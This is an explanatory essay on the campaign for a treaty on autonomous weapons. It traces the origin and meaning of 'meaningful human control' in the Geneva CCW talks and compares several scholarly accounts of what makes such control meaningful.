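# "Meaningful human control" and "digital dehumanisation" in the campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons

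## Autonomous weapons, the Geneva talks and the treaty campaign

Campaigners for an international treaty on autonomous weapons have made their case with two phrases, "meaningful human control" and "digital dehumanisation". They think people must keep meaningful control over the use of force, and they object to what they call digital dehumanisation, which means reducing people to data and then harming them on the basis of that data. Governments have discussed such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. Readers need some knowledge of the weapons, the law of war, and the unusual procedure by which the Geneva talks reach or fail to reach decisions to understand what happened to the two phrases there.

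### Which weapons are autonomous

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies or selects targets and attacks them without further human intervention. UN documents usually use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. The definition depends on two steps, selecting a target and applying force to it, which specialists call the critical functions. A drone that takes off, navigates and refuels by itself is not an autonomous weapon in this sense if a person still picks the target and fires.

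The mechanism of an autonomous weapon can be quite crude. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes sensors that measure such things as heat, shape, speed or weight. The weapon strikes when the readings fit a "target profile", a generalised description of a kind of target, such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. Artificial intelligence may play a part but is not required. The ICRC counts even a landmine as a rudimentary autonomous weapon, because a footstep or a wheel sets it off without anyone deciding at that moment to strike that person or vehicle.

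Warships have carried a more sophisticated example for decades. A close-in weapon system is a radar-guided gun that shoots down incoming missiles. Because a sailor would often be too slow, the crew switches on an automatic mode in which the system tracks and fires at anything that approaches like a missile. Someone usually watches and can stop it. By contrast, the crew of an MQ-9 Reaper, an American drone flown by satellite link from a ground station, watches the video, chooses a particular vehicle and fires a missile at it. The drone's crew may be on another continent, but they choose the specific target and the moment of attack, while the ship's crew chooses only the area of sky and the period in which the gun can fire.

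Some weapons are harder to classify. A loitering munition circles over an area until it finds a target to dive onto. Some models wait for an operator's approval, while others meet the definition of an autonomous weapon. Decision-support software recommends targets to a person, who formally decides whether to attack. The ICRC excludes this software from its definition, although it raises some of the same concerns.

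According to the ICRC, armed forces currently use autonomous weapons mostly against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and with an operator supervising in real time. Mines are a harmful exception. The organisation is worried about the trend towards swarms, AI in targeting, and use against more kinds of targets in more situations. Activists say that drones able to strike independently have already appeared in a few conflict zones, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), but they have not yet been widely deployed.

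### Three rules of war and who must apply them

International humanitarian law (IHL) is the law of armed conflict, and three of its rules recur throughout the debate. Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Under the rule of proportionality, they may not launch an attack they expect to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Under the rule of precautions in attack, they must do everything feasible to verify the target, minimize civilian harm, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

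These rules bind people and states, not machines, so a weapon's software cannot break them. The ICRC insists that commanders and combatants cannot hand the legal judgement over to a machine, even if they leave technical tasks to it.

Someone who activates an autonomous weapon has to apply the rules in advance to whatever may later match its target profile, whereas a soldier firing a rifle can apply them to the person in the sights. The ICRC concludes that users must satisfy themselves that every possible strike would be lawful, throughout the area and period in which the weapon is active. This looks manageable for some targets. A weapon that responds to the sonar signature and shape of a type of enemy submarine is unlikely to hit a merchant ship. But a weapon that responds to the utility trucks enemy soldiers have taken over may well hit the same model full of fleeing civilians.

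People are harder still, because their legal status can change within seconds. IHL protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and the ICRC points out that a soldier laying down a weapon and a soldier about to shoulder one could look much alike to a sensor. Proportionality raises a similar problem, because the expected harm depends on who is near the target at the time of the strike. Precautions do too, because a person can cancel an attack only if the weapon allows it and leaves enough time.

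Lawyers disagree about what counts as "an attack" by an autonomous weapon. If a weapon can strike ten times after activation, that could be one attack or ten, and an attack could begin at activation or when something triggers the sensors. The ICRC considers each engagement of a specific person or object a separate attack. It dates the start of the attack to activation because, after that point, no human makes the assessment the law requires. The definition matters a good deal when campaigners ask for human control over *individual attacks*.

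Some governments have argued that no new law is needed because existing IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons and is clear enough. The ICRC agrees that IHL applies, and derives strict limits from it, but observes that states disagree about what those limits are. This disagreement is its main legal reason for wanting a treaty. The reason seems a good one, because a limit that only some armies recognise gives little protection to people facing the others.

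### Geneva, where one state can say no, and New York, where states vote

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty through which states ban or restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. The prohibitions are in protocols that states negotiate separately and attach to the convention. *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a guide from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), lists five so far. One of them, from 1995, bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. States agreed on it before any army had used such a weapon, which makes it a precedent of interest to campaigners against autonomous weapons.

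The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026) explains that consensus, unlike unanimity, requires only that no state formally objects. A government may join a consensus while disliking parts of the text and put its reservations on record, but a single government can block a decision by objecting. Mexico has complained of a "veto power" in disarmament bodies that work this way, and *Majorities, Not Consensus* (2021), from the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH, urged the CCW to change to majority voting. The case for consensus is that disarmament touches national security, so governments are more likely to honour what they have all accepted. This argument has some force, because a treaty on autonomous weapons that the main producers had rejected would not limit their arsenals, at least at first.

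After three years of informal meetings, from 2014 to 2016, the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017. Every party may take part, and states outside the convention, international organisations and non-governmental organisations can also attend. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a chronicle of the group's work, records that the group had eleven guiding principles by 2019. In its 2020 round, the group considered, as possible common ground, the statement that IHL places obligations on states, parties to conflict and individuals, "not machines", but then failed to agree on a substantive report.

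In 2023 the parties gave the group a more concrete task, to formulate by consensus the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". This wording allowed for anything from a binding protocol to a political declaration. The group's chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, has worked through successive drafts of what delegates call the rolling text. In November 2026 a review conference of the CCW ordered further work on an instrument but still did not decide whether it would be binding.

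The UN General Assembly in New York, by contrast, can vote, and it often does so on disarmament. Ebo and Prizeman count 49 votes on the 63 proposals that its disarmament committee adopted in one recent session. Human Rights Watch (2024) reported that on 2 December 2024 states voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for a resolution that created a new UN forum to discuss autonomous weapons. The following year's resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (UN General Assembly, 2025), passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions.

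Even when they pass by such large majorities, General Assembly resolutions are generally only recommendations. The Assembly can, however, open treaty negotiations under rules that permit voting, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, and a treaty made that way binds the states that choose to join. A phrase therefore needs majority support in New York, while in Geneva every party, including Russia and the United States, must at least be willing not to block it.

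### The campaigners and the Red Cross

Seven non-governmental organisations founded Stop Killer Robots, the coalition behind the treaty campaign, in New York on 19 October 2012 and launched it publicly in London on 23 April 2013, according to the coalition's *Our campaign and call to action* (2013). At the time, it demanded a complete, pre-emptive ban on "fully autonomous weapons". It now has more than 300 member organisations and asks for a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. This change of message affected its vocabulary.

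Human Rights Watch, one of the seven founders, coordinated the coalition until 2021. A month after the founding meeting, it published *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page case against "killer robots" written with a Harvard Law School clinic (Human Rights Watch, 2013). The organisation had already worked for the ban on blinding lasers, and it chairs the international campaign that led to the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines.

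Article 36, another founder, is a much smaller British organisation of policy and advocacy specialists, and it coined the phrase "meaningful human control". It is named after article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The two can be confused because the provision comes up in the same debates. It obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. An "article 36 review" is this legal check, which a government carries out on its own weapons, and not a review by the organisation.

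Rappert, Moyes and colleagues (2012) contrasted such official reviews with the broader, less formal part that civil society plays in setting standards for weapons. They thought the reviews rather narrow and wanted campaigners to give them more attention. The ICRC regards reviews as essential but insufficient, because each state conducts its own and interprets the law for itself.

The ICRC is separate from the coalition. It is a humanitarian organisation with a mandate from states to promote IHL, and it deals with armies daily. Its demands are nonetheless close to the campaign's. It wants a binding treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, ban those that target people directly, and restrict the rest by type of target, duration, area and situation of use.

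### Framing, rules and standards

Campaigners choose their words to frame an issue, which means presenting it so that one problem, one culprit and one remedy stand out. Many of them know this first-hand from landmines. Diplomats long treated anti-personnel mines as a military matter. Armies found the mines useful, so the task was to make armies lay them with care. The CCW's mine protocol still took this approach even after states tightened it in 1996. It required minefields to be fenced and monitored, and it limited how long mines could stay live.

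Campaigners against mines talked about farmers and children who lost their legs long after the soldiers had gone home. In this framing, the problem was the mine itself, which explodes whether a soldier or a child steps on it. The blame fell on the governments that kept making and laying mines, and careful fencing looked like a weak remedy. In 1997 a large majority of states agreed on a ban, outside the CCW, though several military powers never joined. The framing was surely not the only cause. It also helped that "Ban anti-personnel landmines" was easy to turn into law, because a drafter could define the object as one set off by the presence, proximity or contact of a person.

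"Meaningful human control" describes a relation between a person and a weapon, and "digital dehumanisation" describes a way of treating people. Neither phrase names an object, so it is less obvious what kind of law they could become. Legal theorists distinguish between rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit, fixes in advance what the law forbids. A standard, such as "drive with reasonable care", leaves more to judgement in the particular case, so drivers, police officers and courts have to work out what it requires on an icy road at night.

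Stop Killer Robots' *About Us* uses both phrases in a single sentence about the coalition's aims, which include norms that "ensure meaningful human control over the use of force" and "counter digital dehumanisation". Some looseness can help the phrases as slogans, because governments and citizens with quite different worries may each read their own into them. It is unclear whether they can also serve as law, because a commander about to activate a weapon, or a court later reviewing what it hit, needs to know what the words require.

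## Where "meaningful human control" came from and what its authors meant

The phrase "meaningful human control" began as a complaint about British policy. In March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a junior defence minister, assured the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence had described a drone that searches an area for a type of target and reports to a supervisor, and said it was "only a small technical step" from there to a drone that fires based on its own sensors. The ministry considered this "entirely legal" as long as someone could show that the system properly assessed the principles of international humanitarian law.

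In *Killer Robots* (2013), Article 36 compared the minister's promise with the doctrine note. It released the paper on 23 April, the day of the coalition's London launch, with a press release headed *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013). If both official statements were true, "human control" had to cover a drone that picks its own targets, and the promise guaranteed little. Article 36 asked for a positive obligation in international law to keep individual attacks under "meaningful human control". The word "meaningful" may have come from its request that the government spell out its policy so that it would not be "so ambiguous as to be meaningless".

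Article 36 said it was not enough for a person to set some parameters for a weapon's mission, since somebody always does. At a minimum, it wanted the people planning an attack to have adequate information about the area, the suggested target, the objectives of the mission and the effects of the weapon. An operator had to start the attack by a positive action, and those responsible had to be accountable for the outcome. Two months later, the Foreign Office minister Alistair Burt told the House of Commons that for the few defensive systems with an automatic mode "there is always a person involved in setting the parameters" (the debate is reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics*, 2013). He meant this as reassurance, but it was what Article 36 had called insufficient. The coalition's account, *United Kingdom debating killer robots*, described the British statements as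 commitments to "meaningful human control", although the pledge Burt had quoted did not contain the word "meaningful".

### The person at the fire button

In November 2013 Article 36 took the argument to Geneva in a memo for CCW delegates, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*. The memo assumed that no state would defend a weapon that moves freely and kills without reporting back. The problem was the field's jargon, in which a person is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot fire without them, and "on the loop" if they supervise it and can override it. Article 36 asked delegates to imagine a person "in the loop" who presses a fire button every time a light comes on, with no other information.

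This person is in the loop, since the weapon would not fire if they fell asleep. But an engineer could replace them with a wire running from the light to the gun, and every attack would go ahead as before. They do not know what the light means, so they have no reason to press the button on one occasion and not on another. A human can therefore be in the loop without having control. Article 36 (2015) later summarised the point for British MPs, saying that control must amount to more than pressing a button on a computer's instructions.

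The memo also describes a type of weapon that leaves the commander some control even though no human picks the object it strikes. A sensor-fused weapon, such as the SMArt 155 artillery shell, searches an area for objects that match certain parameters, like the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and strikes the first one it detects. Article 36 warned that a tractor, a lorry or a school bus could match too. But the commander places a search area of known size shortly before launch, and the shell searches for only a limited time before it detonates or neutralises itself. If the area is small and the time short, one can expect the commander to know what else is there and to apply the law accordingly.

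A person can be in the loop without controlling anything, and a commander who lets a sensor make the final choice of object may still have considerable control. Article 36 wanted delegates to stop talking about the loop and ask what constitutes meaningful human control over individual attacks, answering first for weapons they already had. This was shrewd, because a government that cannot explain how it controls its existing weapons is in a poor position to give assurances about future ones.

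### What earlier texts had said

Little of this was new as a moral claim. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), founded by four academics, declared in its *Mission Statement* (2009) that "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people". In 2010 most participants at an experts' workshop in Berlin endorsed a statement that warned of "the loss of human control" over lethal force and called for at least one person to be responsible for every decision to use it. Three members of Article 36, Bolton, Nash and Moyes, had themselves called for a ban in March 2012. Their *Ban autonomous armed robots* drew "a red line at fully autonomous targeting" and compared such weapons to landmines, which also respond to a signal with violence. These texts are much more about what machines must not do than about what the human must do.

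The nearest forerunner was Peter Asaro, a philosopher and co-founder of ICRAC. Asaro (2012) had already argued in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* that including a human in a lethal decision is necessary but not sufficient. The person must also have time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, and must be accountable. In his version of the fire button, a poorly trained person sits before a screen that streams a list of targets and presses a button to authorise each attack. He thought such a person may be no better than an automaton. He wanted a human being to be "meaningfully involved" in each decision to use lethal force.

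The *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2013) is dated 9 April 2013, two weeks before Article 36's paper appeared. In it, Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur, warned that a human with the power to override a machine may still be "de facto out of the loop", because the machine may decide within nanoseconds and on data its supervisor cannot access. Heyns also insisted that a human being somewhere must take the decision to use lethal force. But he did not use the phrase "meaningful human control", and his main proposal was for national moratoria and a panel of experts.

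*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2014 paper from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), credits Article 36 with coining "meaningful human control". It adds that both supporters and opponents of autonomy had already spoken of "human control". Asaro had already developed most of the idea, and Article 36 gave it a short name. Article 36 used the phrase to hold a government to a promise it had already made and to express a ban as a duty.

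Article 36 also asked for somewhat less than Asaro. He wanted a human to make an informed decision about the lives at stake "in each and every use of force", a standard that a sensor-fused shell would have difficulty meeting. Article 36 demanded control over each *attack*, and accepted that one attack might include several target objects.

### The words of the phrase

Richard Moyes of Article 36 explained the wording most fully in *Key elements of meaningful human control*, a paper for a CCW meeting in April 2016. *Key elements* starts from two premises: most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, and a human who presses a fire button without understanding what is going on does not exercise control in any substantive sense. Some human control is therefore necessary, and it has to be substantial. The word "meaningful" expresses this requirement without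 specifying how much control is enough.

Critics called "meaningful" vague, which is a more serious problem when drafting law. Article 36 replied that "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" or "necessary" could be used instead, but would be just as vague until states defined the control they had in mind. It still preferred "meaningful". It thought "appropriate" tied the answer to the context and "effective" and "sufficient" were about outcomes, while "meaningful" was broader and suggested human meaning instead of something bureaucratic or technical. The point about outcomes is probably the strongest, because a general could call a weapon effectively controlled on the grounds that it had hit few civilians, even if nobody had known what it was going to hit.

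The choice of "control" over "judgement" set the campaign apart from the United States. A Pentagon directive of November 2012 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) accepts that the law needs human judgement, and treats control as the mechanism for applying that judgement to a weapon's operation. A commander who judges a situation well at noon, then sees a bus full of civilians turn into the road five minutes later but has no means of responding, has judgement without control. Article 36 did not ask for absolute control, since the use of any weapon involves some uncertainty.

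One question was whether programmers could exercise the control in advance by writing the rules of war into the software. UNIDIR expected some people to argue that good design and reliable functioning were control enough. Article 36 rejected this because the law addresses people. A machine only carries out a process, such as firing at certain heat patterns, and a human commander has to anticipate that process when deciding whether a planned attack is legal.

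The part of the phrase that speakers most often drop, "over individual attacks", is also the most important legally. The rule of precautions binds the people who "plan or decide upon an attack", so the attack is the unit to which human judgement applies. Article 36 inferred that a machine may not move from one attack to the next without a new human judgement on each.

Article 36 did not insist that every target be treated as a separate attack, but it wanted some limit on how large an area and how long a period one attack could cover, because it feared that autonomous weapons would encourage armies to stretch the concept of an attack. A commander who approved a week of strikes across a province as a single "attack" would formally have made the judgement the law requires while knowing almost nothing about any particular strike. A promise to comply with existing law would not prevent this, because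 the meaning of the law's terms would have changed.

Without those last three words, it is unclear what people are supposed to control. UNIDIR noted in 2014 that some speakers meant control over weapon systems and others meant control over the critical functions. Human Rights Watch, in *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), wrote of control over whom to target and when to fire. This is closer to Asaro's demand and stricter than requiring control over an attack that may include several targets.

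### Four elements of control

In its 2016 paper, Article 36 divided human control into four elements. Moyes and Heather Roff, a researcher at Oxford and Arizona State University, developed them for the same meeting. They offered the elements as working tools in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016) and did not claim that the list was complete.

Control starts with *predictable, reliable and transparent technology*. A predictable weapon responds in expected ways. A reliable one seldom fails and is designed not to cause a catastrophe when it does. Transparency means the people who use the weapon can understand how it works. Roff and Moyes wanted operators to be able to query a system about the goals and reasoning behind its actions, through an interface suited to soldiers in the field and not only to "an ideal user in a lab".

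Next, the user needs *accurate information* about the outcome sought, the technology and the context. A commander should know what the attack is for and what it must avoid. They should know the weapon's target profile, including objects that fit it by mistake, and how the weapon applies force, because a large blast and fragmentation warhead endangers bystanders whom a narrow projectile would spare. They should also understand the place where the weapon will operate. Article 36 argued that, in environments of equal complexity, a larger area or a longer period of independent operation means less control, because people come and go and the commander's own intentions may change. A wide stretch of sea may still be easier to understand than a smaller area on land. In its 2017 paper, Article 36 added that these factors interact, so a weapon with a broad target profile might need tighter limits on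 area and time.

Article 36 also required *timely human judgement and action, and a potential for timely intervention*, because information goes out of date. A person has to activate the weapon while what they know about the situation is still true. If the weapon will operate for long, someone may need to be able to stop it. Roff and Moyes let "timely" range from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology and the context. For systems too fast for any human, they accepted intervention by "another system, process, or human". Letting another machine switch off a weapon may well make it safer, but it is hard to see why this should count as *human* control unless a person has at least decided when it should happen.

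Finally, there must be *accountability to a certain standard*. It begins with the commander who launched the attack and extends to those who build and maintain the technology or supply the information. Roff and Moyes thought accountability also works in advance, since people who expect consequences take more care.

The main additions to the 2013 list are the requirements for the technology and the chance to intervene. None of the elements comes with a threshold. Article 36 acknowledged this, using the example of a weapon that strikes an enemy group's vehicles one after another. If the group is in a bounded area that the commander knows, a single legal judgement about all the vehicles may be reasonable. As they spread out, the commander knows less about the surroundings of each, and at some point the judgement becomes meaningless. Article 36 did not say where that point lies. It argued that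 existing law does not settle the matter either, which is a fair answer to governments that think existing law is enough but gives commanders little guidance.

### Before, during and after hostilities

Different people are responsible for different elements, at different times. An operator who receives an unpredictable weapon cannot make it predictable by paying attention. Roff and Moyes therefore divided human control into layers and gave them Latin names from the just war tradition.

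The layer before hostilities (*ante bellum*) covers design, development, acquisition and training. Engineers can make a weapon predictable and give it a usable interface, and those who buy it can set rules on where soldiers may use it. Roff and Moyes cited biologists who halted work on recombinant DNA in the 1970s as evidence that researchers can restrain themselves. But they doubted that weapons designers would do so unprompted, and there was no agreement yet on what form of control designers should aim for.

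During hostilities (*in bello*), a commander uses the weapon and guidance produced by this earlier work at a particular time and place. Soldiers distinguish between the tactical level of the single engagement, the operational level of the campaign and the strategic level of the war. Roff and Moyes placed the duty of control at the tactical level, so a general cannot satisfy it for the attacks in a campaign just by approving the campaign plan.

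Investigation and punishment come after hostilities (*post bellum*). Some lawyers worry that nobody could be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. Roff and Moyes thought much of this worry comes from treating the weapon as an agent, like a soldier who disobeys. If it is a tool, the person in control of it is responsible for its use. Roff has compared autonomous weapons to the marine mammals that navies use to locate mines. A handler who fails to train or look after the animal may be guilty of dereliction of duty.

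The layers make the account more realistic, but a government could point to careful testing and thorough training and claim that there was plenty of human control, whatever happened at the moment of attack. Roff and Moyes guarded against this by making control over attacks the purpose of the other layers, so that good design can support the commander's judgement but not replace it.

### A placeholder for states to fill in

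Article 36 acknowledged that it had not fully defined "meaningful human control". In 2016 it described the phrase as a way to structure a debate rather than conclude one, and in 2017 it called it a "placeholder". Governments would first accept that some human control was necessary, which was hard to deny, and then have to negotiate how much. Roff and Moyes expected the final decision on where to draw the line to be political, not purely technical.

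This plan appealed mainly because it avoided the need to define a robot. Delegates in Geneva could not agree whether "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS) meant a broad class of weapons, some of them acceptable, or only the unacceptable ones. Some states used the term broadly yet repeated that LAWS "do not exist yet", which kept their existing weapons out of the discussion. Technical definitions also become outdated quickly. Article 36 proposed defining LAWS by what they lacked, as weapons that operate with elements of autonomy and "without the necessary forms of human control". Delegates would then have to describe a human duty, which changes more slowly than the technology. Article 36 conceded that such a description was unlikely to produce a single hard boundary.

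At the first CCW meeting of experts in 2014, many states welcomed the phrase as a basis for discussion, while others said it needed more work. Later that year, UNIDIR recognised its appeal for diplomats. The phrase gave governments and the public a common language that required no technical knowledge, pointed to an aim they might share, and did not require them to predict how artificial intelligence would develop. It also left room for ethics, which a purely legal or technical approach tends to crowd out. UNIDIR considered two rival starting points, the predictability of a weapon's compliance with IHL and the presence of human intent, and found that human control could accommodate both. Moyes was among the experts UNIDIR had consulted, so its view was not entirely independent, but its paper describes the concept as an approach to discussing the problem and "not a solution" to it.

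UNIDIR also listed questions that states would have to answer before they could turn the phrase into a norm. How would anyone control a weapon whose communications the enemy has jammed, when jamming is one of the main military reasons for wanting autonomy? What would happen between two advanced armies whose machines react faster than people can follow? Would a norm cover weapons that nobody objects to? The analyst Paul Scharre had already pointed out that many existing, uncontroversial weapons failed one proposed minimum standard. But UNIDIR thought a precise definition was perhaps unnecessary, since IHL functions without defining terms such as "unnecessary suffering".

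By 2019 the debate had moved away from defining the technology and toward human control, much as Article 36 had hoped. The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), a research group, told the GGE that a majority of states agreed that human control was a relevant concept, and recommended it over definitions of autonomy. Asaro, speaking for ICRAC, welcomed the shift but added that states that wanted genuine meaningful human control would, by definition, not be using autonomous weapons. Article 36's elements, by contrast, could allow a weapon that selects its own targets within a small area and a short time.

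## What makes control meaningful: four accounts tested on hard cases

Article 36 left states to decide how much human control is enough. During the diplomatic talks, scholars proposed answers, four of which differ enough to lead to different conclusions about the same weapon. Under all four, a person who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on lacks meaningful control. They differ on what is missing: information, a machine that responds to the right things, someone who can stop it, or staff to check the target beforehand.

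### Control as armies practise it

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, looked for a definition that soldiers would recognise. Writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, they compared what campaigners had asked for with how armed forces use weapons today. They concluded that human control is meaningful under three conditions:

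- Human operators make "informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons".
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
- Proper design and testing of the weapon, and proper training of its operators, ensure effective control over its use.

The person at the fire button fails this test. A fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft beyond visual range passes, even though everything the pilot knows about it comes from sensors and computers, and a computer guides the missile. Operators may also rely on other people, as long as the reliance is not "blind trust". A pilot can bomb a target that someone else selected, and each of them is accountable for their own part.

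Horowitz and Scharre thought a definition was useless if it condemned weapons that nobody objects to. In 2014, ICRAC had asked that commanders have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of rapidly calling off the attack. Horowitz and Scharre replied that soldiers have lacked perfect awareness since at least the catapult, and that they could not call back a stone after releasing it from a sling.

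This is a good objection to ICRAC's wording, but a standard based on present practice can hardly be used to criticise that practice. They also left open whether control must be over each attack, the rules of engagement or the weapon's design, and whether meaningful human control is a new legal requirement or only a way of complying with existing law. In an April statement, CNAS (2015) took no position on whether the Geneva talks should adopt the concept.

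Merel Ekelhof also began with military practice, but argued in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe what people do in targeting. She had earlier worked through an example in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the ICRC's blog that gives her views, not the organisation's policy.

In her example, an F-16 pilot has to bomb a military compound at night, in heavy rain and under thick cloud. The bombs steer themselves by satellite. Before take-off the pilot receives a description of the target, its coordinates, an aim point, an estimate of the likely civilian harm, recommended weapons and a weather forecast. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already approved the target. The pilot flies to the area from which the bomb can reach the compound, the bomb's computer suggests when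 to release it, and the pilot presses the switch. The pilot never sees the compound, gathers intelligence about it or does a legal analysis.

The pilot's role resembles pressing Article 36's fire button, yet nobody considers an F-16 an autonomous weapon. One could say that the pilot lacks meaningful control, which would condemn a routine mission, or that a good briefing is enough to provide it. Ekelhof thinks that whether the pilot has control may be the wrong question. People exercise control when they set objectives, approve targets, estimate civilian harm, choose weapons and impose restrictions, and often none of these decisions is the ultimate one. She therefore asks whether the military organisation ensures control over the critical decisions, and describes this as "distributed control". Her research drew on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners.

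The Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* makes a similar point with an imagined strike that kills six noncombatants, after which the public asks only about the operator and forgets both the weapon's designers and the planner who authorised its use in that campaign. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* calls the operator "a latecomer" who can influence the weapon only if its designers made that possible.

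Writing for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, one of the concept's early proponents answered this criticism. They pointed out that Moyes's original arguments never required physical control of the weapon, and that human control covers all the structures people create to manage war. This is fair to Roff and Moyes, whose layers of control ran from design to investigation. Ekelhof's criticism applies better to people who talk as if control lay entirely with the person who pulls the trigger. Her own account has a different weakness: it sets no threshold for how much human judgement the process must contain. If everybody in an organisation makes a small part of the decision, nobody may be in a position to notice a mistake.

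### Control as responsibility

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) adapted an account of when a person is responsible for an action from the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that the process leading to the action must respond to reasons and must be the person's own. For example, an agoraphobic might see somebody in the street who needs help and know that she ought to go out, but stay indoors because of her phobia. Her behaviour comes from her own mind, but it does not respond to the reasons she recognises.

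Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process through which people act. They set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, which they call tracking and tracing.

*Tracking* means that the whole system, people and machines together, must be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. The test is how the system would behave if things were different, however many devices lie between the person and the final effect. If children were present at the target, and this would give the commander a reason to hold fire, the system would have to hold fire too.

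They illustrate failure with software that had learned to tell photographs of wolves from huskies. It gave good results, but it relied on the background, because most of the wolves had been photographed in snow. It would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf. A weapon could likewise hit only enemy vehicles in trials while responding to something that happened to accompany them.

*Tracing* requires that at least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. This person need not be present when the weapon fires. Similarly, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving.

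Oddly, the account implies that a commander has meaningful human control over a weapon even when she knows it cannot comply with the law and uses it for an unlawful attack, because the weapon serves her reasons, bad as they are. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this and regard control as necessary but not sufficient for the acceptable use of a weapon. In this case, a court would at least know whom to convict.

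A harder problem is whose reasons the weapon should track, because the definition allows for those of commanders, designers, legislators and others, who may want different things. Veluwenkamp (2022) found the account ambiguous and devoted half of *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* to resolving the ambiguity.

Other scholars of law and ethics have asked what the human is there to do, and have identified three roles. As a fail-safe, a person prevents a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or causing excessive harm. As the bearer of accountability, a person makes it possible to convict somebody if the weapon's actions break international law. As a moral agent, a person takes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property, so that no machine takes them. Control is meaningful only if people fill all three roles, but how much control this requires depends on the weapon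 and the setting. The role-based account distinguishes five levels, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects targets and a person must approve each before the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can stop it.
5. A program selects and attacks targets within limits set beforehand, with no further human involvement.

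Levels 1 and 2 would be the default for every weapon. States could agree on exceptions based on what a weapon attacks, where it operates and how predictable it is. They might accept level 4 for a purely defensive system that fires only at objects. Level 5 would be ruled out unless the limits on area and time were so tight that a person had in effect chosen the target.

This account would be the easiest of the four to turn into a treaty, because a government could use it to work out what applies to a weapon the negotiators had not thought of. But the levels only describe who does what, not whether the person does it well, so the account also requires operators to be able to understand why the machine recommends a target and to be trained in the machine's limits.

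### Can a programmer exercise control in advance?

All four accounts assume that an autonomous weapon could escape human control. *Autonomous control is human control*, a post on the ICRC's blog that does not represent the organisation's policy, disputes that autonomy hands decisions to a machine. It argues that people write the software that determines, unless something malfunctions, when the weapon attacks and how it responds to its surroundings. On this view, an army that chooses an autonomous weapon merely replaces a live human decision with a decision process that people specified earlier. Meaningful human control then consists of whatever human or technical measures ensure that the operation follows the commander's intent and the law, which may or may not include having a person in the loop.

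The post corrects the careless habit of talking as if a machine wanted to seize a decision from its operator. Some readers objected that nobody can anticipate what a weapon will do if it keeps learning. The author answered that developers would have to restrict what it could learn and verify the restrictions before anyone used it, but left open whether each significant new behaviour would need its own legal review.

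A better reply does not depend on learning. Suppose a programmer programs a munition to attack any radar with a certain signal. Two years later, an enemy crew parks such a radar beside a hospital. A person wrote the targeting rule, but nobody has made a decision about the hospital. The programmer could not have known about it, and the commander who launched the munition may not know either. Under the rule of precautions, the commander, not the programmer, had the duty to check.

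Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven show how people can lack meaningful control of a weapon even when its makers understand it perfectly. The programmers know its limits but do not feel responsible for its use, because they assume commanders will use it sensibly. The commanders accept responsibility but have had too little training and overestimate what the weapon can do. Everything it does comes from human decisions, but no single person both understands it and expects to answer for it.

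The blog post concedes that operators may end up making only "broader, more policy-like decisions", and that the law will sometimes require a good deal of direct human involvement. This leaves little disagreement in principle. The remaining question is how broad a decision can be and still count as control over an attack, and the fact that people wrote the software does not help to answer it.

### Verdicts on three cases

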